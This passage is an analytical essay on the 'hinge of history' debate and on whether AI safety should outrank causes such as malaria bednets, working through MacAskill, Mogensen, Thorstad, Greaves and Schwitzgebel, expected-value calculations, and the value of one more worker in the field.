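In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill in the journal *Analysis*, Mogensen (2022) argues that MacAskill assesses a different claim from the one Parfit made. Mogensen and MacAskill were both philosophers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute at the time. MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people will live after us. If we knew that was true, we would know that humanity was going to survive, so preventing extinction would not be urgent. Parfit meant nearly the opposite,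 that our survival is in doubt and depends on what people do now.

Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected number of future people is vast. This sounds like a small change, but it ruins MacAskill's calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that it is the first of a million. The expected number of centuries is about 900,000, so it is tempting to say that this one has a 1 in 900,000 chance of being the most influential. The correct method is to work out the chance in each case and then take the average:

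0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 10%

In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last generation. That gives us at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. This is still small, but more than ten trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion. In a comment on the EA Forum post of Mogensen's paper, Vasco Grilo used this method to estimate the prior for the present century at just under 1%, close to the 1 in 100 row of the table.

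Nearly all of the extra probability in the corrected prior comes from short futures, a problem a commenter had already noticed in Ord's prior. In the example with a million centuries, this century gets its 10% from the case where everyone dies, so there are no later centuries that could be more influential. If the future is long, we are still very unlikely to be its most influential people. The higher prior therefore doesn't show that anyone can secure a long future. It means only that MacAskill can't rule this out without first looking at the evidence on extinction risk and on what people could do about it.

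### Will later people do better?

The second argument in MacAskill's paper, which doesn't depend on priors, is that our descendants should be able to use money better than we can if knowledge keeps improving. He asks whether an educated European in 1600 should have spent money trying to improve the long-run future directly or passed it on to us. Educated people then believed that witches could summon storms, that werewolves lived in Belgium and that piles of straw produced mice, and they accepted slavery and torture. Almost anyone today would want them to have passed the money on. Knowledge has kept improving since then. Scientists only developed the idea of nuclear winter in the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value the existence of future people, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book.

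The argument is convincing for 1600 but much less so for recent decades. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill credits as a major influence on the post, pointed out that pioneers such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann discussed the dangers of advanced AI when the field began. Other scientists worried about germ warfare early in the twentieth century. MacAskill had claimed that nobody could have known about these risks, but he conceded that this was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong". Shulman also thought that 1960 might have been a much better time than now for one more altruist to work on such risks, because hardly anyone else was doing so and founding a field does more good per person than making an existing one 1% bigger.

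Mogensen thinks the argument makes the wrong comparison. People deciding whether to spend or invest need to compare the two options at one point in time, rather than compare spending at different times. Suppose a unit of resources did one unit of good in 1600, whether people spent or invested it, and does ten units today either way. Spending has become ten times more effective, but this gives nobody a reason to invest instead. He also doubts that MacAskill can separate spending from investing. Recruiting altruists counts as investing, while persuading a society to abolish torture seems to count as spending, although both work by changing people's values. For a longtermist, almost all good spending is meant to benefit people much later.

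Better knowledge will also be useless to later people if they no longer have a choice to make. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" to describe how a short period of entrenched power can turn into a longer one. MacAskill's example begins with the leaders of a world government. The weight of the argument from knowledge therefore depends on how likely lock-in is, which is also the weakest part of Karnofsky's case.

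### Could the special moment be a simulation?

Bostrom argued in 2003 that if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, most people with experiences like ours may be living in one. MacAskill applied this to the hinge of history in a 2019 post. Historians today study the industrial revolution much more than fourth-century Indonesia, and our descendants would probably simulate the most important period more than any other. So the more decisive our own time seems, the more likely it is that we are simulated. Anyone who accepts Karnofsky's argument about digital people should take this possibility seriously, since the same technology would make such simulations possible.

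Living in a simulation would weaken the case for preventing extinction. The simulated future would probably be short anyway, and the people running the simulation might start another when it ended. MacAskill therefore argued that evidence that we are at the hinge of history shouldn't make us much more confident that we are at the real one.

Shulman replied with invented numbers. Suppose that people at the true hinge can affect 10⁶⁰ future lives and that simulators later make 10⁵⁰ copies of them, while people in an ordinary period can affect 10⁵⁵ lives and simulators make 10⁴² copies of them. Dividing the influence by the number of copies gives 10¹⁰ lives for someone who seems to be at the hinge and 10¹³ for someone in the ordinary period, so a person who seems to be at the hinge appears to have less influence. But the copies think exactly as the original does, so if everyone who seems to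 be at the hinge decides to protect the future, the original does too, and that decision can affect 10⁶⁰ lives instead of 10⁵⁵. Shulman concluded that extra simulations don't reduce the influence of the real people, unless most of the value in history lies inside the simulations.

Which calculation is right depends on unsettled questions about how to make decisions when many others are certain to decide the same way. MacAskill didn't want to rely on the argument either. He thought that when people seem to be at the hinge of history, a more ordinary explanation is that some of their arguments are weak.

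### What difference would it make?

MacAskill wrote in 2019 that existential risk might deserve significant resources whether the probability of living at the hinge of history is 30% or 0.1%, and he never concluded that people should stop working on it. The probability does affect how much longtermists should put aside for later by saving, building a movement or doing research. He favoured a mixture of acting now and investing. Shulman answered that the movement was already investing most of its resources, since large donors still held most of their money and young members were still building their careers.

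It also matters how far into the future people can send money. One commenter knew of no reliable way to pass resources on to future centuries. Another, Greg Lewis, argued that the present only needs to be compared with times that our savings can reach. MacAskill responded by considering a weaker claim, that we are among the most influential people of the next 1,000 years. He still found this unlikely, because the best arguments for our influence apply just as well to the next few centuries. But a donor who thinks that lock-in could come within twenty years may be unable to send money even that far. Such a donor should spend most of the money before lock-in, whether or not some distant century would have been more influential.

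MacAskill thought it mattered whether this was the most influential time ever or just an enormously influential one, though some readers disagreed. One of his reasons was that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's view of AI implies that this is the most influential time, so anyone who finds that hard to believe should also doubt their view of AI. The logic is valid, but it allows a guess about the number of future people to outweigh direct evidence about AI.

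### How MacAskill changed his mind

By 2025, MacAskill was giving the direct evidence much more weight. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he distinguished an "outside view", which expects broad trends to continue, from an "inside view", which looks at how something works. He had been informally checking their predictions, and he thought the inside view had done better on the spread of COVID, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become much better. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, and investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

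Four successes picked from memory are not a proper test, and he said he wished he had kept a formal record. The second reason is stronger. In his paper, he had criticized the arguments for the hinge of history for being informal and for using no data and generally no trends. Researchers now have plenty of both for AI capabilities, including the mathematical results of 2026, but still have very little for lock-in.

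*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he published in March 2025, also departs from the idea that later people will do better. It warns that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade while people keep thinking at their usual speed. If the twentieth century had happened that fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Superintelligent advisers could help with some of these decisions, but others would come before the advisers existed. For example, countries might agree to share power only while none of them knew who would end up with it.

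In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than extinction or AI taking control from humans. Two-thirds of the variance would remain, so this century would not settle everything, and some later century might settle more. But a third is a very large share for one century. If 100,000 centuries each settled an equal share, each would account for a thousandth of one percent.

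His work has changed to match. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill had spent the past year on proposals for steering the world through the transition to superintelligence. He still considers the question of when to give, but on a much shorter timescale. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), he and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss keeping some money to pay for AI labour during the intelligence explosion, and how donors might spend money after it.

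Ord once gave the claim much better starting odds than MacAskill did, but he is now more doubtful than MacAskill about an explosion. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks self-improving AI probably won't cause one, because writing code may not be what limits AI research. He still wants governments to prepare now, with a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable deal between the United States and China. He also recommends work that would be useful whether human-level AI arrives next year or after 2040.

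### Flattering claims can be true

The idea that one's own generation will decide the future is flattering, especially to people who already work on the problem, which is a reason to check the evidence more carefully. Bayes' rule shows how much vanity could matter. Suppose the prior probability that this century is decisive is 1 in 100, and that people would always find the case convincing in a decisive century but in only one ordinary century out of a hundred. Being convinced then raises the probability to about 50%. If vanity means they would be convinced in one ordinary century out of ten, the Bayes factor falls from 100 to 10 and the probability to about 9%, which is still well above zero. Vanity also doesn't change some of the evidence, such as AI models' test scores.

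MacAskill himself wrote in the 2019 post that he disliked using biases "as a way of dismissing an argument outright". People can also err in the other direction. A commenter pointed out that Lucretius and Isaac Newton both saw rapid progress around them and explained it away as a sign that the world, or human civilisation, was young and still catching up. Believing that one lives in ordinary times can also be appealing because it doesn't require anyone to act.

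In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival states at once, saying this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill uses this as an example of how people overrate their own time. Li Si exaggerated, and he was flattering a king, but he was right about the opportunity. Qin defeated the last of its rivals in 221 BC, and the king became the first emperor of China.

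## Does it follow that only the AI transition matters?

Someone can believe that AI makes this century decisive and still think that giving out malaria nets is an excellent use of a life. Some people in the AI safety community find it hard to believe both. Once they accept that AI matters most, they start to treat other work as noise. That step needs four premises:

1. The future is vast, and it contains nearly all of the value that present decisions could affect.
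2. The effects of most present actions wash out, meaning that they fade or become impossible to predict.
3. The AI transition will have lasting effects, and people can predict which actions would improve them.
4. No other work has lasting effects that people can predict.

If all four are true, and people should do whatever has the highest expected value, then work on the AI transition is the only work that matters much. If the fourth is false, AI may still be the top priority, but other causes are also serious candidates.

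One writer on the EA Forum came close to making the whole argument. The writer was more than 75% confident that longtermists who put impact first should work on AI or on something that influences its development. The writer argued that advanced AI would probably be either extremely good or extremely bad and that no other cause had comparable stakes, so there was little reason to spread people across several causes. In the comments, the writer suggested that 95% of longtermists should work on AI, but defined this work broadly enough to include studying psychology, writing fiction about AI, going into politics and making a lot of money.

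A commenter agreed that the future depends mostly on when and how people build human-level AI, but thought the post too dismissive of other dangers. The commenter argued that a nuclear war could kill everyone first, or change how countries build AI, so a person with the right skills might do more good by preventing one. This argument rejects the fourth premise but accepts most of the others.

### How the numbers get so large

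In 2003, Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people at a time, which means about 10²⁹ lives lost per second of delay. With 10 billion biological humans around each star instead of simulated people, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

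Bostrom concluded from this that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, should care far more about safety than speed, even though the argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. If the resources last a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

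In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill work out what this means for a donor with $100. Distributing bednets saves a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and they guess that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The $1 billion then lowers the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by 1 in a trillion. Multiplying that by the expected number of future lives gives the top row of the table. They make similar calculations for pandemics and asteroids.

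| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10²⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. Their smallest, 10¹⁴, is what they would expect if people never left Earth, never created digital minds and lasted about a million years. Even on that estimate, spending on AI safety would do 4,000 times as much expected good per dollar as spending on bednets.

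The same table is evidence against the fourth premise. On the main estimate, preventing pandemics does eight billion times as much good as bednets, so it is hardly negligible. AI safety does 5,000 times as much good as pandemic prevention, but this advantage comes from a guess, and Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. The comparison also favours AI, since they assume carefully targeted spending on AI safety but general spending on health systems for pandemics.

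Their conclusion is also weaker than the slogan. They claim only that the best options for the far future do much more good than the best options for the near future, and they deny that near-term benefits are small in absolute terms. They think it possible, though unlikely, that distributing bednets is the best thing anyone can do for the far future.

One critic complains in *Against Longtermism* (2020) that people could fiddle with the numbers and use this reasoning to stop the funding of any charitable cause. The arithmetic supports this. If 10²⁴ lives are to come, spending $100 on reducing extinction risk saves more lives in expectation than spending it on bednets, provided it lowers the risk by more than 1 in 4 × 10²⁵. Nobody could measure a probability that small, so almost anyone with a story about extinction can claim to do more good than a malaria charity. Greaves and MacAskill include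 the smaller estimates partly to address this worry, and AI safety is the only one of their three examples that still does better than bednets in the last column.

### Do the effects of other work wash out?

The second premise seems plausible because most effects are hard to trace for long. Nobody can say whether a school that opened in 1650 made the world of 2026 better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the expected effects of many decisions fade. They look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, which last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, and lock-in under a superintelligent AI is another. If the world could still end up in either a better or a worse persistent state, anything that changes the probability of each has expected effects that don't fade.

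This is a good reason to pay special attention to AI, but it doesn't make AI the only exception. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) asks whether longtermists should care about just a few risks or a much wider set of activities. The candidates include economic growth, space settlement, saving money for later generations, and improving moral values and institutions. Someone who thinks that only AI matters has to rule out all of these.

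Lock-in makes it harder to conclude that only the AI transition matters. If powerful AI will preserve whatever values and institutions exist when it arrives, they matter more than they would in an ordinary century. In the past, the effects of a campaign to change how people think about farm animals might have lasted only a generation. Just before lock-in, the same campaign could affect animals for as long as civilisation lasts. A stronger third premise therefore weakens the fourth, unless the animal campaign counts as AI work.

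The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2023), thinks that AI work washes out as well. He argues that nobody is justified in expecting anything they do now to have a noticeable good effect more than a billion years from now. He invents longtermist arguments for terrible conclusions. In one, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightens the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. The war would then raise humanity's chance of lasting that long from 13.3% (0.98¹⁰⁰) to 14.0% (0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰). In another, humans are almost certain to destroy themselves within 10,000 years and take many other species with them. The kindest thing they could do for the next billion years would then be to die out peacefully now, leaving the planet to other species such as dolphins.

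Schwitzgebel, who doesn't want a nuclear war, thinks people can easily invent such stories, attach numbers to them and choose the ones they like, because they have no good way to test them. He adds that even if someone could guess the direction of an effect, the probability of larger effects might shrink faster than the stakes grow. If a $100,000 donation has a one in ten quadrillion chance of leading to a trillion extra happy lives, that possibility is worth one ten-thousandth of a life. If each tenfold increase in the number of lives is twenty times less likely, the next possibility is worth half as much, the one after that a quarter as much, and so on. Together they are worth no more than 1/5,000 of a life, however large the future might be.

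Greaves and MacAskill had considered a similar worry. A medieval longtermist, like MacAskill's European of 1600, would probably have spent money badly, perhaps on spreading Christianity by force, and modern longtermists may be making equally big mistakes. But people have to act on the possibilities they know about, and Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to suppose that money for AI safety is as likely to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer.

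That answer is reasonable for the next few decades, though incomplete, since worry about AI risk has also led people to found and fund AI companies. It is much weaker for the next billion years. If an AI company avoids a disaster in 2030, what happens afterward still depends on people or machines whose choices nobody can foresee. Schwitzgebel ends by welcoming the longtermists' practical proposals as ways to help the next several hundred years. His argument leaves plenty of reasons to work on AI safety, but it removes the far-future multiplier that made everything else look tiny by comparison.

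### What if later centuries are just as dangerous?

The table of lives per $100 assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it can expect an enormous future. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks what happens if the danger continues. He starts with a simple model that Ord and a colleague developed. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

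v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only 4v, or four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the ones that follow, which adds up to v/r. The expected gain is therefore

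f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk cancels out. If r is 20%, a 10% reduction raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If r is 2%, a 10% reduction raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. When the risk is higher, the same percentage reduction removes more of it, but the expected future is shorter.

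In this model, a higher risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it, though most people would expect it to. If the comparison is between reductions of a fixed size, a higher risk weakens the case, since cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5v when r is 2% and only 0.05v when r is 20%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a similar result with an economic model in which people care less about the future because it might not arrive. Acknowledging the risk of extinction therefore reduces their incentive to prevent it.

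Thorstad considers several assumptions that might restore the astronomical estimates. One is that later centuries are more valuable. If r is 20% and the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, a 10% reduction in this century's risk is worth 0.5v. If the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much, the reduction is worth 4.5v. If every century is worth the same, cutting the risk by 10% in all of them, forever, is worth five-ninths of v. These are large benefits, but they are far smaller than trillions of lives per $100.

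Reducing risk this century is worth far more if later centuries are safe. If r is 20% this century and the risk then disappears for a million centuries, the same 10% reduction is worth 0.02 × 1,000,000v, or about 20,000v. That is 200,000 times as much as before, solely because the later centuries are no longer dangerous. The case for putting the AI transition ahead of everything else therefore depends on the danger being concentrated now. If humanity must survive two centuries at 20% before the risk falls to 0.01% per century, Thorstad's figure for the gain is 160v. With ten dangerous centuries it is about 27v, and with fifty it is back to 0.1v.

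Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon. Settling other planets would mostly help against natural risks, which Ord puts at about 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. A hostile AI could presumably follow people to Mars. Richer societies may choose to spend more on safety, but each country benefits from the others' spending and so tends to leave it to them. People may also become wiser, though nobody has explained how this would make the world thousands of times safer.

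But Thorstad leaves one possibility aside in a footnote. A superintelligent AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage every other risk. People who think that only AI matters usually have this in mind, so his paper doesn't refute them. But for them to be right, a safe AI has to arrive soon and keep the risk of extinction extremely low for an extremely long time. Their argument therefore depends again on lock-in, where Karnofsky's evidence is weakest.

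*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) criticises longtermists for ignoring background risk, the danger that remains after an intervention succeeds. If that risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to last four more centuries, or about 40 billion lives at 10 billion per century. The smallest estimate in the table above is 2,500 times larger.

AI safety could still be very cost-effective in Thorstad's simple model. Suppose that AI causes all of the risk and that $1 billion reduces it by 1%, as Greaves and MacAskill guess. The gain is 0.01v, or 100 million lives if a century contains 10 billion. That is 10 lives for every $100, which is 400 times better than bednets and a strong reason to fund AI safety. But bednets would be better if the 1% guess were a thousand times too high, whereas an advantage of trillions would remain after almost any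 mistake. According to an anonymous summary of a later version of the argument, *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), he concludes that existential risk should be treated as one of several competing global priorities.

### Would AI make other work pointless?

Another argument for the same conclusion, which doesn't depend on a vast future, is that AI might soon make bednets and animal campaigns useless, even if they are worthwhile in normal times. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares ways of doing good, kept hearing this argument from other effective altruists and examined three versions of it in July 2025.

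Some people expect aligned AI to solve the other problems itself. The researchers replied that if this takes five years, the lives saved in the meantime still count. They also doubted that a lack of intelligence is always the obstacle. Scientists have invented highly effective treatments for HIV, but the United States has dismantled much of the system that paid for and delivered them. The researchers cited an estimate that political failures of this kind will cause 14 million deaths by 2030. AI can also help people who oppose a cause. Efforts to end factory farming face this problem in a way that efforts to end malaria do not, because meat companies will use AI to make factory farming more profitable. An AI that shares most people's present preferences may not object.

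A commenter thought the researchers were too cautious about meat grown without animals. They had expected the factories to take years to build, but the commenter argued that AI could design better processes and rich investors could put up many plants at once. The researchers conceded that this was a weak part of their case, but they were still unsure whether people would want to eat the meat and whether the law would let companies sell it.

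Another commenter pointed out that a bednet lasts only about three years, so AI should change a donor's mind about bednets only if it will transform the world within about four. That seemed unlikely in 2025, but it seems more likely to someone who agrees with Jack Clark that AI will probably be building its own successors by the end of 2028. Even on that timeline, bednets matter because a child has to survive malaria to benefit from whatever AI brings.

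In the second version, misaligned AI kills everyone, so nothing else anyone achieves will matter. The researchers answered that a full nuclear war would also make most other work pointless, yet hardly anyone thinks people should drop all other work to prevent one. AI may well be more dangerous. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear weapons. But a 10% chance of doom still leaves other work with about 90% of its expected value. In some bad futures, people also survive under a tyranny, or animals in much larger factory farms, and earlier work on those problems would matter more.

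The third version is that AI will disrupt the economy, politics and technology so much that today's plans will soon be obsolete, so people working on other causes should save their money and wait. The researchers pointed out that this argument applies equally to most current work on AI. Some knowledge will keep its value, such as whether chickens can suffer, and a movement that stops working for ten years may have no experts left when it wants to resume. They also cited Bertrand Russell's 1951 forecast that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation in ruins or the world under a single government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy continued to matter.

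Several commenters thought the researchers had chosen too easy a target. One said the main argument for prioritising AI is that it is a much bigger deal than anything else. Someone who believes this can accept that bednets will work as well as ever and still think the money should go to AI. The researchers replied that they had deliberately chosen a narrower question, and that comparing whole causes was too big a project for one post. The commenter is right that the main argument is about AI's relative importance, but other causes can be less important than AI without being worthless.

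A second commenter took a middle position, that AI reduces the value of other work by 50–90%. The researchers accepted that AI could take "chunks" out of the value of many projects, but said it could also add to others. For example, making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons becomes more important if more people can learn from AI how to use them. A reduction of 50–90% makes a project only two to ten times less valuable. That could settle a close decision, such as whether to fund a fifty-year research programme or a campaign that will finish next year, but it is tiny compared with the multipliers in the longtermist calculations.

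A third worried that people would use the post as an excuse to make only small changes to what they were already doing, without asking whether they could do much more good elsewhere. The researchers acknowledged the danger. They hadn't worked out which causes would matter most if AI arrived soon, and they thought somebody should do so quickly.

A more modest argument for concentrating on AI is that a small group should specialise. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* wished that effective altruism were big enough to diversify, but thought that with a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, it could reasonably commit them to something so important that nobody else was doing effectively. This argument works even if many other things matter, but it gets weaker as governments and companies take up the problem.

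Treating AI and other causes as alternatives may be a mistake. In a follow-up that November, *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?*, Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) observed that AI doesn't fit comfortably into any of the movement's usual categories of global health, animal welfare and existential risk. MacAskill wants the movement to make the AI transition "a major focus (but far from the only focus)" and to take up causes beyond what people normally mean by AI safety.

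### What about the people who need help now?

Even if every number in the longtermist calculation were right, someone could reject the conclusion on moral grounds. Many people believe that they owe more to those who are alive now than to people who may never exist, or that they have special duties to their families or to the victims of past injustice. Greaves and MacAskill reply that ordinary moral permissions no longer hold when enough is at stake. In wartime, for instance, people may have to give up luxuries, leave their families and risk their lives. They don't extend this argument to atrocities, which they think a good long-run outcome would almost never justify. They also argue that a donor who has already set aside money for charity makes no great sacrifice by giving it to AI safety instead of a malaria charity. That is true, but a child who goes without a bed net as a result still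 bears the loss.

Other critics object to adding up tiny benefits. On the Greaves and MacAskill figures, $10,000 saves two or three people from malaria, or reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in ten billion. The second option improves each future person's prospects by a minute amount at most, and looks better only because there are so many future people. Some moral theories hold that a very small benefit to each of a great many people can never outweigh saving someone's life. Heikkinen (2022) uses such theories in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* to dispute the claim that strong longtermism is compatible with most plausible ethical views.

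Greaves and MacAskill respond that these theories would excuse too much. A British person deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a tiny difference to anyone else's chances, as could a voter or someone cutting their carbon emissions, yet some of them surely have a duty to act. In a footnote, they concede that none of these people has to give up a chance to save many identified lives. This only partly helps their critics, because a bednet charity doesn't know which children it will save either, though each child who gets a net has their risk reduced by far more than one in ten billion.

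The small probabilities trouble people for another reason. Suppose someone can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the certain option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always recommends such gambles, however small the probability, as long as the prize is large enough.

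Avoiding fanaticism is difficult. A long row of gambles can start with a certain benefit, with each later gamble offering a slightly lower chance of a far bigger prize. Anyone who refuses the last gamble must refuse a step somewhere along the row, and so turn down an arbitrarily larger prize because of an arbitrarily small drop in the odds. For this reason, Greaves and MacAskill tentatively side with expected value. They also note that a country spending $1 billion on AI safety would be acting on a chance of about 1 in 100,000. That is ten times a cyclist's risk of dying in 35 miles of riding, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet against that risk. They find the case of a single donor less clear, since hardly anyone makes everyday decisions based on a chance of one in ten billion.

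They list fanaticism among the weakest points in their argument, along with uncertainty about long-run effects and the cost-effectiveness figures. Thorstad thinks the combined effect of these problems matters more than any one of them. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he said he was sceptical of objections that claim to find a single fatal flaw in longtermism, and preferred to combine many ordinary objections. It seems right to treat the four premises the same way, because someone who is 80% confident in each, independently of the others, should be only 41% confident that all four are true.

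### Urgent without longtermism

Nobody needs any of this philosophy to worry about AI, because an AI that killed everyone would kill the people who are alive now. Bostrom considered this in 2003. For someone who cares only about existing people, he wrote, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of their lives. He put that on a similar scale to poverty, hunger and disease, which would make preventing it very important but not overwhelmingly so. (He added that the stakes would be far higher if people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the benefits of settling space.)

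Greaves and MacAskill's guesses can be used to compare AI safety with malaria prevention. If there is a 0.1% chance that AI kills all of the roughly eight billion people alive today, and $1 billion would prevent this in 1% of cases, the money saves 80,000 lives on average. Each life then costs $12,500 to save, about three times the price with bednets. But they chose 0.1% to be cautious. The median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%, which lowers the price to $250 per life, one-sixteenth of the price with bednets. Anyone who thinks the danger is that high, and that it will come within the lifetimes of people alive today, has an excellent reason to fund AI safety even if they ignore the distant future.

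The advantage is much more fragile than it was with 10²⁴ future lives. If the $1 billion prevents one catastrophe in 2,000 instead of one in 100, the price rises to $5,000 per life and bednets are the better buy. The price also rises as donors give more, since they tend to fund the best projects first. Greaves and MacAskill wrote when only one major foundation treated AI risk as a key focus, and they call this neglect crucial to their argument. They weren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

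## How does a claim about history become a personal stake?

The claim about the century starts to become personal because AI safety has been short of people as well as money. If the future depends on the AI transition and hardly anyone is working on it, then each person who joins seems to matter a great deal. Someone who has never felt important can reach this conclusion by dividing the size of the stakes by the number of people working on the problem.

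### Eight billion lives and 1,100 workers

The estimate of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025 comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the EA Forum. About 600 worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. The author used Google's Gemini Deep Research to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate their staff numbers. Several readers thought the total was too low. It counts people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses academics who study the same problems under another name. It is also too high in places. The post counts 25 workers at one institute, but a reader who worked there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

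Suppose that these 1,100 people, over their whole careers, cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. This number is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Each person's equal share of the reduction is 0.01 ÷ 1,100, or about 1 in 110,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 75,000 lives saved per worker on average. At $4,000 per life, Greaves and MacAskill's figure for bednets, a donor would have to spend $300 million to save as many lives, which would take 6,000 years of giving $50,000 a year.

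These figures count only people alive now. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the number of people still to come, 10¹⁴, would raise each worker's share to about 900 million lives, and their main estimate would raise it to nine quintillion.

Career advice turns the claim into a question about how to spend the day. 80,000 Hours takes its name from the number of hours in a typical career. If a career saves 75,000 lives, each hour of work saves almost one, and two hours off means almost two lives not saved. Few people do this calculation, but some seem to feel this way about their free time. In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, the presenter Luisa Rodriguez said that one burden of the work is knowing that every moment spent on board games or on holiday is time not spent reducing existential risk.

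Even if the calculation is right about the career, it overstates the value of the hour spent on the board game. That hour usually comes at the end of the day, when people are tired, and is worth much less than their average hour.

### Two readings of the same number

Someone with a 1 in 110,000 chance of making the difference between survival and extinction will almost certainly (99.999%) not make it. The chance is slightly higher than that of tossing seventeen heads in a row. In this example, even the whole field would probably make no difference, because in 99 cases out of 100 humanity either survives without its work or dies out despite it.

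Both readings feel true for good reasons. If the inputs are right and expected value is the right standard, someone comparing this career with another should use the figure of 75,000 lives. The near certainty of making no difference describes how the work will turn out for almost everyone who does it. Unlike a doctor, who sees patients recover, an AI safety researcher who lives to 2060 will have no way to find out whether the world would have ended without them.

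People go wrong when they use one reading where the other applies. An average of 75,000 lives doesn't mean this worker will save 75,000 people, so a worker who changes jobs isn't abandoning 75,000 people. Rounding a small probability down to zero is equally wrong when eight billion lives depend on it. The example also ignores everything short of extinction. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model or helps write a better law has made a difference in the ordinary sense, even if humanity was never going to die out.

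### What one more person adds

Someone deciding whether to join the field needs to know how much better off it would be with them, and the average contribution isn't much help with that. Early recruits tend to add more than later ones because they can start with the most obvious and important problems.

Suppose that every doubling of the field reduces the risk by the same amount. Growing from one person to 1,100 takes about ten doublings, so each reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. The second person to join doubled the field, and so saved about eight million lives in expectation. The next doubling takes 1,100 more people, so each of them reduces the risk by about 1 in 1.1 million, which saves about 7,500 lives in expectation.

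Replaceability reduces the number again. An employer who can't hire one applicant will usually hire another. If the second choice would do the job 80% as well, the first choice adds only the other 20%, or 1,500 lives. This discount is too large if the second choice goes on to do something else useful, because the field then gains from both of them. It doesn't apply to people who start projects nobody else would have started.

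The work can also do harm. Research on controlling AI systems may make them more profitable and so speed up the race to build them, and a clumsy campaign may put politicians off the subject. If there is a 60% chance that someone's work helps and a 40% chance that it does equal harm, the expected benefit is 300 lives, 20% of what it would be if the work were certain to help. At even odds the expected benefit is zero, and if the work is more likely to harm than help, the person would do better not to do it.

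| Assumption (each row keeps those above it) | Net chance of preventing extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
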